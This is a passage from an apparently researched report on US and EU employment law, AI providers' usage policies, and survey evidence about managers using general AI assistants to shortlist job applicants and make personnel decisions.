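The Illinois law applies most broadly. House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act. Its definition of AI, quoted in *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* (Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026), covers any machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A general assistant fits that definition. According to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026), employers must give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and must not use it in a way that has a discriminatory effect or use zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics.

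The statute leaves open what a notice should contain and how the employer should deliver it. An early draft of the state's rules would have required notice whenever AI influences or facilitates a decision, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Draft AI Notice Regulations* (2025). The state published a formal proposal in May 2026 and temporarily withdrew it within weeks. The law firm Seyfarth stressed in *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) that the statutory duties remained in effect.

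Illinois requires notice for the manager's shortlist, and very probably for her summaries too. A summary is "content", and the statutory definition sets no minimum level of influence. A firm that bans this use has no reason to tell applicants that it uses AI, so one manager who breaks the ban can put the firm in breach of the notice duty. The firm could send every applicant a precautionary notice, but it would then be announcing a use that it forbids.

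California has a second set of rules, under its employment discrimination law, with a scope similar to that of its privacy regulations. Since 1 October 2025, these rules have applied to employers that use AI or other data processing to "facilitate human decision-making" in recruitment, hiring and promotion, according to Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025). A ranking facilitates the manager's decision, and so does a set of summaries that saves her from reading 40 CVs. As the law firm Akin notes in *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), employers must keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, but the employer has no such data to keep if the manager used a private account on her phone.

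### Colorado and its exemption for chatbots

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement (the law firm Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the starting date.

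The new law covers technology whose output people use "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The employer's duties begin when the output materially influences a consequential decision, such as hiring someone or setting their pay. To count as a material influence, the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending people. The manager's list of five easily meets both conditions. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

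The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes a presumption from the adopted text. If a system ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree.

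Business groups had argued for narrower coverage. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted a presumption that general-purpose tools fall outside the law wherever a human keeps full authority over the decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, criticized an October draft that presumed a tool had influenced a decision when its output matched the outcome. Crenshaw argued that this treated correlation as causation, since the presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer had independently reached the same conclusion as the tool. The objection is fair for a single case, but only the employer can know how the reviewer worked, and a rejected applicant could almost never prove influence without some presumption.

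A covered employer must give notice beforehand, and a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must tell the person in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The manager's firm would owe this explanation to 35 people, and would have to find out what she had done before it could give it.

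General assistants may be exempt from all of this under a provision that the legislature rewrote in 2026. The 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, excluded from its high-risk category any technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, make recommendations and answer questions, provided it was subject to an accepted use policy against generating discriminatory or harmful content. The exemption did not apply if the technology, once deployed, made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A chatbot that ranked applicants was therefore covered by the law regardless of its use policy.

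Senate Bill 26-189 replaced the 2024 law but kept the exemption in a different form. The use policy must now prohibit people from using the generated content in a consequential decision. The technology must also not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for such use. The legislature dropped the proviso about what the technology does once deployed. A chatbot that meets both conditions is not automated decision-making technology under the Act, so the employer has no duties under the Act for that chatbot.

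The manager's case depends on who counts as "a person". Read literally, the term includes her, and she intended to use the assistant for a hiring decision, so the exemption would not apply. The Act's liability provisions support this reading, because there the legislators wrote "by the developer" when they meant uses the developer intended. But on a literal reading the exemption would almost never apply, since anyone who uses a chatbot in a decision presumably intends to. A court might instead consider what the companies that sell or deploy the product intended. In that case, a firm that told its recruiters to shortlist with the assistant would lose the exemption, while a firm that had banned such use might keep it even if a manager broke the ban.

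It is also unclear whose policy counts. The provider's usage policy is the obvious candidate, but the text does not say who must write the policy, so the employer's own written ban might qualify. If it does, and if courts do not read "a person" literally, the firm would not have to explain anything to the people the manager rejected, even though its ban failed to stop her. Colorado would then have reintroduced a purpose test into a law that regulates decisions.

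The summary variant has its own exemptions. One covers tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for "human review of administrative processing", an unclear phrase that may not describe choosing whom to interview. Another, which fits better, covers summaries for human review if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. Plain summaries pass this test, but a summary that calls an applicant "slightly underqualified" contains an inference, and language models often add such remarks unasked.

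### The triggers compared

The table shows how each trigger applies to the manager's two requests if she accepts the five names without opening a CV and the summaries contain no assessments.

| Trigger | Law | "Best five of 40" | Summary of each CV | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | Illinois HB 3773 | Yes | Very probably | January 2026 |
| Any use that facilitates the decision | California civil-rights rules | Yes | Probably | October 2025 |
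| Material influence | Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, unless the chatbot exemption applies | Probably not | January 2027 |
| Substantial assistance, as the city defines it | New York City Local Law 144 | Yes | Probably not | July 2023 |
| Replacement of human judgement | California privacy rules | Yes, for covered businesses | Probably not | January 2027 |
| Sole automation | GDPR Article 22 | Probably | Probably not | May 2018 |

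The laws differ more when a person does some of the work. If an employer gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores, New York's rule does not apply, because the automated score does not outweigh the others. The decision is not solely automated either. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) uses this arrangement as an example of what an employer must disclose to an unsuccessful candidate.

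Under the narrower triggers, an employer can avoid the duties by adding a human reviewer, which is a good result only if the reviewer exercises real judgement rather than approving whatever they see. The wider triggers avoid that problem but cover uses that leave almost no record, such as asking an assistant to summarise a document. An employer has little chance of giving accurate notice of those uses unless it monitors what its managers type.

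### Discrimination law

Ordinary discrimination law applies however small a part the AI played. An employer may not reject people because of their sex or ethnicity, and often may not use a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group unless it can adequately justify that practice. US lawyers call this second kind of discrimination disparate impact, and EU lawyers call it indirect discrimination. The practice can be an AI ranking, a written test or a manager's habit of favouring graduates of one university.

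States have mostly confirmed that existing discrimination law already applies to employment decisions made with AI. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents the state's rules as clarifying how existing law applies to AI. In Colorado, neither using automated technology nor complying with the new Act is a defence to a discrimination claim.

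Discrimination law treats an assistant that summarizes applications the same way as one that ranks applicants. If the assistant tends to omit the reasons for career breaks, and the manager then passes over people with unexplained gaps, women who took time off to raise children may lose interviews. They could bring a discrimination claim, but it would be difficult to prove, because one vacancy with 40 applicants gives little statistical evidence and the women may never learn that an assistant was involved. An applicant whose summary wrongly described her as working on a project she had led has no discrimination claim unless the error is connected to a protected characteristic.

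The developer's intended purpose does matter when a court divides liability. Under Senate Bill 26-189, a developer is liable for discrimination only if the employer used the product in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The employer remains liable for its own acts in either case. The Act also voids contract terms that make one party cover the other's liability for its own part in the discrimination. It makes an exception when the employer used the product in a way the developer never intended, as long as the developer met its documentation duties. A developer that excludes hiring in its contract can therefore also require the customer to cover its losses if a manager uses the product for hiring anyway.

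## What providers' contracts allow

A firm that licenses a general assistant also accepts the provider's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with the product. The policy may forbid what the manager did with the 40 CVs. Under the AI Act, it is also evidence of the purpose the provider intends for the product. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all let customers use AI in employment decisions under their terms, as long as a person is involved.

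### Human review, supervision or oversight

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and name employment as one of those areas. The clause covers any step that materially affects a person's rights or other consequential interests, which must include turning down a job applicant. OpenAI doesn't define human review. In its earlier guidance for ChatGPT's agent mode, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI asked only for "human involvement" in employment decisions. That is a weaker condition, since a person who merely presses "send" is involved. Individual customers may have different terms, because express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

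Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions that materially harm individual rights "without human supervision", and lists employment as an example. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services requires "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that may affect someone's employment opportunities.

Google's written rule used to be stricter. An earlier version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* barred automated decisions in employment and similar fields, with no exception for supervised ones. When Google rewrote the policy, it said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the new text contained no new policies and that enforcement would stay the same. The older wording still appears in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers models for developers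 of medical software. But even that wording applied only to automated decisions, so a manager who sends out the invitations herself can say that she made the decision.

The manager can say much the same under the current terms of all three companies. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't define "review", "supervision" or "oversight", whereas California's privacy regulations spell out what a reviewer has to understand, examine and be free to change. She read five names and their one-sentence justifications before she acted on them. Her firm could argue that this counts as review, though OpenAI could reasonably reply that nobody can review a shortlist without opening a CV.

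### Anthropic's employment list

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 leaves less room for that argument. Employment is one of its eleven high-risk areas, and the entry covers screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates, and hiring, promoting or demoting people. It also covers setting shifts, hours or pay, and evaluating workers' performance or behaviour, including disciplining or dismissing them.

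A customer who uses Claude for a recommendation of this kind must meet two conditions. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. Anthropic counts people as qualified if they have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The customer must also clearly tell the person the decision concerns that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name Claude.

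The manager may well be qualified, if she has hired people before. She still broke the first condition by accepting the list unchecked, and the second by telling nobody. She had to tell the five applicants she invited as well as the 35 she rejected. Anthropic waives the review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for hiring or promotion. That seems right, because shortlisting one applicant usually means leaving out another.

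These conditions have not always applied to internal use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed résumé screening and hiring tools as high-risk, and required a qualified professional to review decisions about an individual. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published in August, limited the high-risk requirements to "consumer-facing" outputs and excluded business-to-business interactions. That version took effect on 15 September 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive that tracks companies' terms, still recorded the phrase "consumer-facing use cases" in the spring. The November 2026 version dropped it, and the requirements now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

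Under the 2025 wording, an employer could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic required neither a review nor a disclosure for an internal shortlist, because the list went to a manager and applicants saw at most a rejection letter. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the duties are the same as before. Perhaps Anthropic always regarded job applicants as consumers, since its 2025 announcement listed employment among the high-risk uses. For an employer that relied on the policy's text, however, the obligation dates from 12 November 2026.

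### Summaries as internal analysis

Anthropic excludes from its high-risk requirements "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not the "ultimate" recommendation delivered. If the manager asks Claude to summarize each CV and picks five applicants herself, she seems to fall within this exclusion, so Anthropic doesn't require her to arrange a review or tell the applicants. The European Commission's draft guidelines lean towards the opposite conclusion in similar cases, because they count analysis as filtering if it influences who reaches the next stage. Illinois very probably requires notice to the applicants too. A firm that relied on its provider's policy to work out its legal duties would misjudge them here, and Anthropic warns customers that its requirements do not replace local law.

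The exclusion's opening words limit it to work that does not "actually provide" a high-risk recommendation. On the better reading, a ranked list of candidates is such a recommendation whoever acts on it, so the exclusion does not apply. Because of the word "ultimate", a firm could argue that every ranking is internal analysis as long as a manager makes the final choice, but the exclusion would then remove most of what the employment entry covers. The wording fits advice better than employment, since a lawyer may use Claude for background research and then deliver advice to a client, while nobody delivers a shortlist to the applicants.

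A summary can also become screening, for example if Claude adds that an applicant is "slightly underqualified". The manager who reads that remark would have to review it and disclose it as a recommendation, but she is unlikely to notice that her duties have changed when it appears in the middle of a page of summaries.

Another exclusion covers carrying out a decision that a person has already made. If a manager has decided on a dismissal without AI, using AI to draft the letter requires no review or disclosure under Anthropic's terms. Drafting the 35 rejections is also excluded, but the shortlist that led to them is not.

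### Uses that providers prohibit outright

The same companies do prohibit some uses. Three of them restrict inferring emotions, and Anthropic prohibits customers from using its product to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement and criminal justice, such as whom to arrest. Law enforcement is one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so Anthropic bars much of the use in one listed area while allowing use in another under conditions.

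| Provider | May customers use AI in hiring decisions? | Must they tell applicants? | May they infer workers' emotions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with human review | No specific duty | No, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Anthropic | Yes, with meaningful review by a qualified person | Yes | No, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Google | Yes, with human supervision | No specific duty | No specific rule |
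| Microsoft | Yes, with appropriate human oversight | Only a duty to disclose AI output to users of applications they build | Not from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics |

OpenAI's rule on inferring emotions is broader than the AI Act's ban, which the Commission limits to inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice. A manager who pastes an employee's emails into ChatGPT and asks whether he is resentful breaks OpenAI's terms but probably doesn't violate the Act's ban.

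OpenAI also forbids customers from evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour, character or biometrics, and gives profiling as an example. If "profiling" means what it does in EU data protection law, this clause forbids ranking applicants on merit, even with human review. The employment clause would then permit very little, so OpenAI probably means something narrower, closer to the social scoring it mentions in the same line. Asking a model to sort applicants by how conscientious they seem would still be risky.

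Some appraisals could violate one of Anthropic's absolute prohibitions. The company forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their communications, including by analyzing data collected earlier. As Cornelißen points out, this covers going through old chat logs to track an individual. A manager who gives Claude six months of an employee's messages and asks for signs of low commitment may therefore be breaking the prohibition in a way that no later review can correct, even though Anthropic allows performance evaluation in general.

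### Conditional permission and the Commission's test

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, a broadly applicable system counts as intended for high-risk uses unless its provider consistently limits it or excludes those uses. OpenAI could argue that requiring human review is a limit. The argument is weak because, in the Commission's view, a system used for hiring has the same purpose whether or not a person is involved. If the Commission is right, these terms leave ChatGPT, Claude and Google's assistant in the high-risk category when the rules start to apply in December 2027.

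For Claude, the conclusion might hold even if the Court of Justice rejects paragraph 12. Article 3(12) of the Act refers to the use that the provider specifies in its materials. Anthropic names the screening and ranking of candidates and sets out how customers must do it, which looks much like instructions for use. The company could answer that it is only setting rules for something customers will do anyway, and that tolerating a use is different from intending it. It also cautions that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases". But it would be hard to persuade a court that terms setting conditions for ranking candidates exclude that use. Awkwardly, the provider with the most protective terms has therefore also given the clearest evidence that it intends the use.

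Anthropic's and Google's general bans on illegal use do not exclude hiring uses either. Whether a hiring use is lawful in the EU depends partly on how the Act classifies the system, so a ban on illegal use cannot determine that classification. Sample prompts for recruiters in a company's sales materials would strengthen the case that the company intends hiring uses, but the case doesn't depend on them.

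Microsoft comes closest to excluding employment decisions. Its application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot describes what the product does and where it falls short. The examples of intended uses are chat, search, summarising, writing help and transcription. Under limitations, Microsoft advises customers to "avoid" uses that could have a consequential impact on life opportunities, including access to employment and the terms of employment.

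On its own, that sentence covers the manager's shortlist, but it appears in a list of considerations for choosing a use case, alongside a reminder that Copilot needs an internet connection. The next item only advises customers to "carefully consider" uses in high-stakes fields, and the same passage refers organisations to the code of conduct, which allows employment decisions with oversight. To meet the Commission's standard of clear and coherent exclusions, Microsoft would probably have to turn the advice into a prohibition and repeat it in the code. It would also have to check the library of scenarios that the card recommends to customers, because a hiring example there would undo the exclusion.

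Conditional permission benefits employers because it leaves the manufacturer's duties under the Act with the provider. Those duties give the provider a strong reason to exclude hiring before December 2027, and it could do so at short notice. Anthropic published its latest policy five weeks before it took effect, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice. A firm that had built its recruitment around an assistant might have about a month to stop using it for hiring, or else become the legal provider of a hiring system.

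Colorado's new law gives providers a similar incentive because its chatbot exemption requires a policy against using the output in consequential decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow such use with conditions, and Microsoft advises against it but does not prohibit it. The exemption will not cover these companies' assistants when the law takes effect in January 2027 unless a court accepts an employer's own ban as the required policy.

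### What a provider can detect

Some providers used to require customers to say in advance how they would use a model. Until 9 November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register the applications they built on its models. It switched to automated and manual monitoring in the same month it launched ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which covered OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, forbade customers to go beyond the use they had declared when they applied for access. The newer code for all of Microsoft's business AI services has no such clause. Declaring a use would have given each customer's system a definite purpose, but the requirement suits a developer with one application better than a firm whose staff use an assistant for whatever they need that day.

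Providers now look for breaches after they happen. Anthropic has a Safeguards Team that does this, and *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company's threshold for acting has fallen. Its 2025 policy allowed it to restrict or end a customer's access if it learned of a violation, but now it need only suspect one. It can also issue a warning. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, notifies users of confirmed violations, and may restrict their accounts after repeated ones. Google and OpenAI both offer an appeal. Microsoft can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

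It is unknown how often any of these providers applies these powers to employment decisions. Google says it looks for fraud, privacy violations and attempts to get round its safeguards, among other things, but its examples don't include automated decisions about jobs. Anthropic cites misuse for influence operations, weapons development and surveillance as a reason for its latest revision. Neither company presents its list as complete, but teams that look for state propaganda networks probably spend little time on how managers shortlist job candidates.

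Even a team that reviewed chats would have difficulty telling whether a user had broken the employment clauses, because compliance depends on what happens outside the conversation. Someone at the provider who opened the manager's chat would see 40 CVs, a request and five names. They could not see whether she read the CVs in another window or passed the list to a colleague in HR to check. They might see that the rejection letter she drafted does not mention AI, but the firm could have told applicants in the job advertisement. A recruiter who met every condition could leave the same record. Under an outright prohibition, the request itself would be the breach, and the provider could look for it in the text or train the model to refuse it.

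Microsoft runs Copilot partly on Claude and partly on OpenAI's models, and chooses the model to suit the feature. Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of products that integrate Claude, so the manager's duty to inform applicants could depend on which model processed her request, and she may have no way of knowing which one did.

The penalties are also poorly suited to these breaches. Cutting off a firm with thousands of users over one shortlist would be disproportionate, so the provider would probably do no more than warn it. If the manager used a private account, the provider would warn or suspend her, and her employer might never find out. The applicants are not parties to the contract, so they generally cannot enforce the review or the disclosure that Anthropic requires for their benefit.

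## Surveys and usage logs: what managers and staff do

A provider that allows hiring decisions with human review can rarely tell whether the review took place, so what happens in practice depends mostly on managers and their employers. Surveys and usage logs give some idea of how often managers use general assistants for personnel decisions. The most familiar numbers come from one survey by a careers website, and several articles misreport them.

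### Six in ten managers

In June 2025, Resume Builder commissioned an online survey of 1,342 US managers with direct reports. About 65% said they used AI at work, and 94% of those said they used it to make decisions about their direct reports. This second group is roughly 820 people, or 61% of all the managers surveyed. The survey's best-known percentages describe only this group, and multiplying them by 61% gives the share of all the managers.

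| What managers said they use AI for | Share of managers who use AI on their staff | Share of all managers surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing performance | 91% | 56% |
| Determining raises | 78% | 48% |
| Determining promotions | 77% | 47% |
| Determining layoffs | 66% | 40% |
| Determining terminations | 64% | 39% |
| Decisions without human input, "all the time" or "often" | 21% | 13% |
| Decisions without human input, "sometimes" | 24% | 15% |

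Most managers who used AI were using general assistants. When asked which tool they relied on most, 53% named ChatGPT, 29% Microsoft's Copilot and 16% Google's Gemini.

Reports that leave out the two filters overstate the results. Allwork.Space (2025) reported in a headline that 66% of managers use AI to make layoff decisions, but the survey supports about 40%. The business newspaper CNYBJ wrote that 78% of managers use AI to determine raises, and a Business Journals passage in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Who Deserves This Promotion?* gives the same 78% as a share "of those surveyed". The correct figure for both is about 48%. *Your manager might be asking AI* (Gilman, 2025), a newsletter for Fortune, identifies the groups correctly.

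Other outlets misreported the share of managers who let AI make decisions without human input. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* put it at 20% but left out that this counts only those who do so often or all the time. Including those who sometimes do raises the share to 45% of managers who use AI on their staff. Proskauer kept the frequencies but set the 20% beside a figure for all respondents, so a reader would think it applied to all managers surveyed, when the share of that group is 13%. Resume Builder was also careless, claiming in one of its own headings that one in four managers have replaced their direct reports with AI, although by its percentages at most 12% of those surveyed had done so.

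### Who answered, and what they were answering

Even with the right denominators, the survey is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Resume Builder helps people apply for jobs, so alarming news about bosses is good publicity for it. It therefore has little reason to ask narrow questions that would produce small numbers, though this doesn't suggest that it invented anything.

The survey's respondents were recruited through Pollfish, an online polling platform, and its write-up gives no response rate, weighting or question wording. Managers had to be at least 25, have a household income of at least $75,000 and at least a two-year degree, and work at a company with more than 11 employees. This excludes many shift supervisors in shops and restaurants, who probably have less occasion to use an assistant.

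The 65% is believable for a well-paid, educated group. The 94% is harder to believe, unless respondents took "decisions about the people who report to them" to mean nearly everything a manager does, as they may well have. Of the managers who used AI to manage their staff, 97% used it to create training materials, which need not concern any particular employee, and 94% used it for development plans. A manager who had done only these things could still have answered yes. "Determining" a raise is also vague, since it could mean looking up the going rate for a job title or asking which of two people deserves more. Axios pointed out that the managers might be organising data for performance reviews or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next.

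It is also unclear what respondents took "without human input" to mean. ChatGPT on its own cannot put a raise through the payroll, so a manager normally has to act on its answer. Perhaps respondents meant that they adopted the answer unchanged. The manager with the 40 CVs did that, but she also typed the request and sent the invitations, which could count as human input. Nearly all the managers told Resume Builder they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation. She might say so too, but she could not disagree about the 35 applicants whose CVs she never read, because she had no opinion of her own about them.

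Managers report less AI use when asked about a specific act. In October 2026, TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* reported a survey by the company Headway in which 33% of 1,000 managers said they had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%. Resume Builder's answers imply that 56% of managers used AI to assess performance. The samples differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap between 33% and 56%, and the fall from 41% to 33% does not necessarily mean that managers are giving up the practice.

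### Surveys since then

ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026), a sister to the Resume Builder survey, has the same weakness to a greater degree. It surveyed 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees, also through Pollfish, but included only those who already used AI to help make decisions about direct reports. Of these, 59% used it to help decide layoffs and 58% to help decide firings. The 59% figure therefore doesn't apply to managers in general, and the title is wrong. The comparable figure from Resume Builder in 2025 is 66%, though that survey included much smaller companies.

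ResumeTemplates.com found that, of the managers who used AI for layoffs, 31% had it consider frequent sick days or medical leave and 14% had it consider age. An employer that selects people for redundancy on those grounds risks a discrimination claim, whatever use the AI's provider intended. The company also found that 43% had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision unsupervised, but does not make clear whether this is a share of all 1,000 managers surveyed or only of those who use AI for layoffs.

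HiBob, which sells HR software, published a more favourable account. The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026) reports HiBob's figures for the use of AI in performance ratings (64%), promotions (51%), pay rises (50%) and redundancies (42%), but does not specify whether these are shares of decisions or of respondents. Among HR professionals who use AI to review such decisions, 57% said it had prompted them to reconsider an employee initially passed over for promotion. HiBob has an obvious interest in that finding. The finding also mostly concerns HR departments, whose AI may be a dedicated product that the employer chose for the purpose.

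### What better surveys leave out

Pollsters and statistical agencies use sounder methods but ask broader questions. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a random sample of US employees, weighted to match the demographics of the US adult population. In August 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. These figures make it plausible that well over half of managers use AI in some way, but they don't show how many use it to manage their staff.

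The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on whom the survey asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three US surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right because most firms are small and most people work for larger ones.

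The 18% comes from the Census Bureau. Until November 2025, the bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a firm whose managers shortlisted applicants with ChatGPT could have answered no. The bureau now asks about any business function. It also asks what workers use AI for, and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed the answers from about 117,000 businesses. Around 10% of the businesses approached had responded. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing and 47% for document analysis, which would include reading CVs and many other tasks.

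Bonney and colleagues also found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function. They conclude in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that workers sometimes use AI without the firm formally adopting it. This is the closest measure of unsanctioned use in official US data, but it is inexact because a small firm may be happy for its staff to use ChatGPT without ever having decided to adopt it.

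European figures have risen quickly and vary with the question asked. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports in *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* that 12% of EU workers used generative AI in 2024, based on face-to-face interviews. The European Central Bank, which asks about AI more generally in 11 euro-area countries, found 26% for the same year. Its figure reached 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The European Commission (2025) put the figure at about one worker in three and found that software automatically set the schedules of 24% of workers.

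Scheduling software is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about its use. In the United States, about 90% said their firms provided tools to evaluate workers, compared with 11% in Japan and an average of 35% in the four European countries. Across all six countries, 23% reported tools for rewarding good performance and 14% reported tools for penalizing poor performance.

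The OECD counted software that the firm provides, with or without AI, so a spreadsheet-like leaderboard would qualify but a manager's improvised question to ChatGPT would not. It found that European firms were much less likely than American ones to provide evaluation tools of any kind, which suggests caution about applying American surveys to Europe.

On this evidence, probably at least a few in ten US managers have used a general assistant at some point in an appraisal or a decision on pay, promotion or dismissal. It is unknown how many let it affect the outcome. The figures barely cover hiring, the subject of most of the laws, because Resume Builder and ResumeTemplates.com asked about existing staff.

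### Whether a written policy changes behaviour

These managers were not necessarily breaking any rule. Proskauer suggested that managers may use AI for personnel decisions more than their employers realise, but most of Resume Builder's respondents said their company encouraged them to use it in managing people. In the ResumeTemplates.com survey, 47% said their company encouraged it and 45% said it did not. Managers who use AI despite a written ban must be a smaller group, which neither survey measured.

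The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) comes closest to comparing workplaces with and without a policy. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). KPMG is an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI.

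The researchers asked employees who use AI whether they had used it in ways that broke company policy, and whether they had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools. About 48% said they had uploaded company information. The table shows how often employees reported similar conduct, grouped by what they said about their employer's policy on generative AI.

| Employer's policy, as the employee reports it | Share reporting such conduct |
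|---|---|
| Bans generative AI | 67% |
| Guides its use | 56% |
| Employee is unsure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG conclude that outright bans may be ineffective and that having a policy does not guarantee compliance. The second conclusion is right, since more than half of the AI users who knew of a policy reported non-compliant use. A firm therefore cannot rely on its policy to ensure that no manager ever pastes a batch of CVs into an AI assistant.

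The first half does not follow, because the 67% figure covers only people who use AI at work and whose employer has banned generative AI. Anyone who obeyed the ban and used no other AI was left out. The same survey contains a hint that some staff do obey. It found that 27% of employees never intentionally use AI at work, and 14% of those gave as a reason that the tools were not approved or allowed. That is nearly 4% of all employees, a fair number given that only 6% reported a ban, though the two groups may not be the same people.

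Other differences between the workplaces also complicate the comparison. Employees at firms without an AI policy cannot break one, even if they misuse AI by, for example, uploading a customer list. Firms where staff use AI heavily have more reason to write a policy, and their staff have more opportunities to misuse the tools. Country differences could produce the same pattern. In emerging economies, 72% of employees use AI at work at least every few months, compared with 49% in advanced economies, and employers in emerging economies are also more likely to have governance policies.

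To measure a policy's effect, researchers would have to compare similar firms before and after they adopted one, or introduce it in some offices of a firm before others, and count forbidden uses among all staff. For personnel decisions, they would have to count managers' uses specifically. The OECD found that between 46% and 91% of firms, depending on the country, had guidelines for algorithmic management, but concluded that researchers still need to study whether such measures work.

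A rule on AI use can only change the behaviour of people who know about it, and many employees do not. In the Melbourne survey, two in five employees said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know whether it had one. The survey also found that 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Gallup found in August 2026 that only 26% of US employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. Such a plan covers more than a list of forbidden uses, but the result gives little reason to think that most employees know what is on the list.

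Line managers would normally explain such a rule to their teams, but half of the 102 heads of HR surveyed by Gallup (2026) had little or no confidence that these managers could show staff how to use AI at work. Resume Builder found that, among managers who use AI to manage their own staff, 32% had received formal training in doing so ethically, 43% had received informal guidance, and 24% had received neither. A year later, ResumeTemplates.com found that 38% were untrained.

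Many staff also use AI tools that their employer does not control. Of the employees in the Melbourne survey who use AI at work, 70% use free public tools, 42% use tools their employer provides and 18% pay for public tools themselves. The groups overlap, and some employers approve of the free tools, so the 70% figure does not measure unsanctioned use. Still, a manager whose firm restricts its assistant will often already use another one.

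### What the logs record

A provider's logs contain what people typed, so they aren't distorted by faulty memory or embarrassment. OpenAI has published two large studies of its logs. Both classify messages using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their typical activities.

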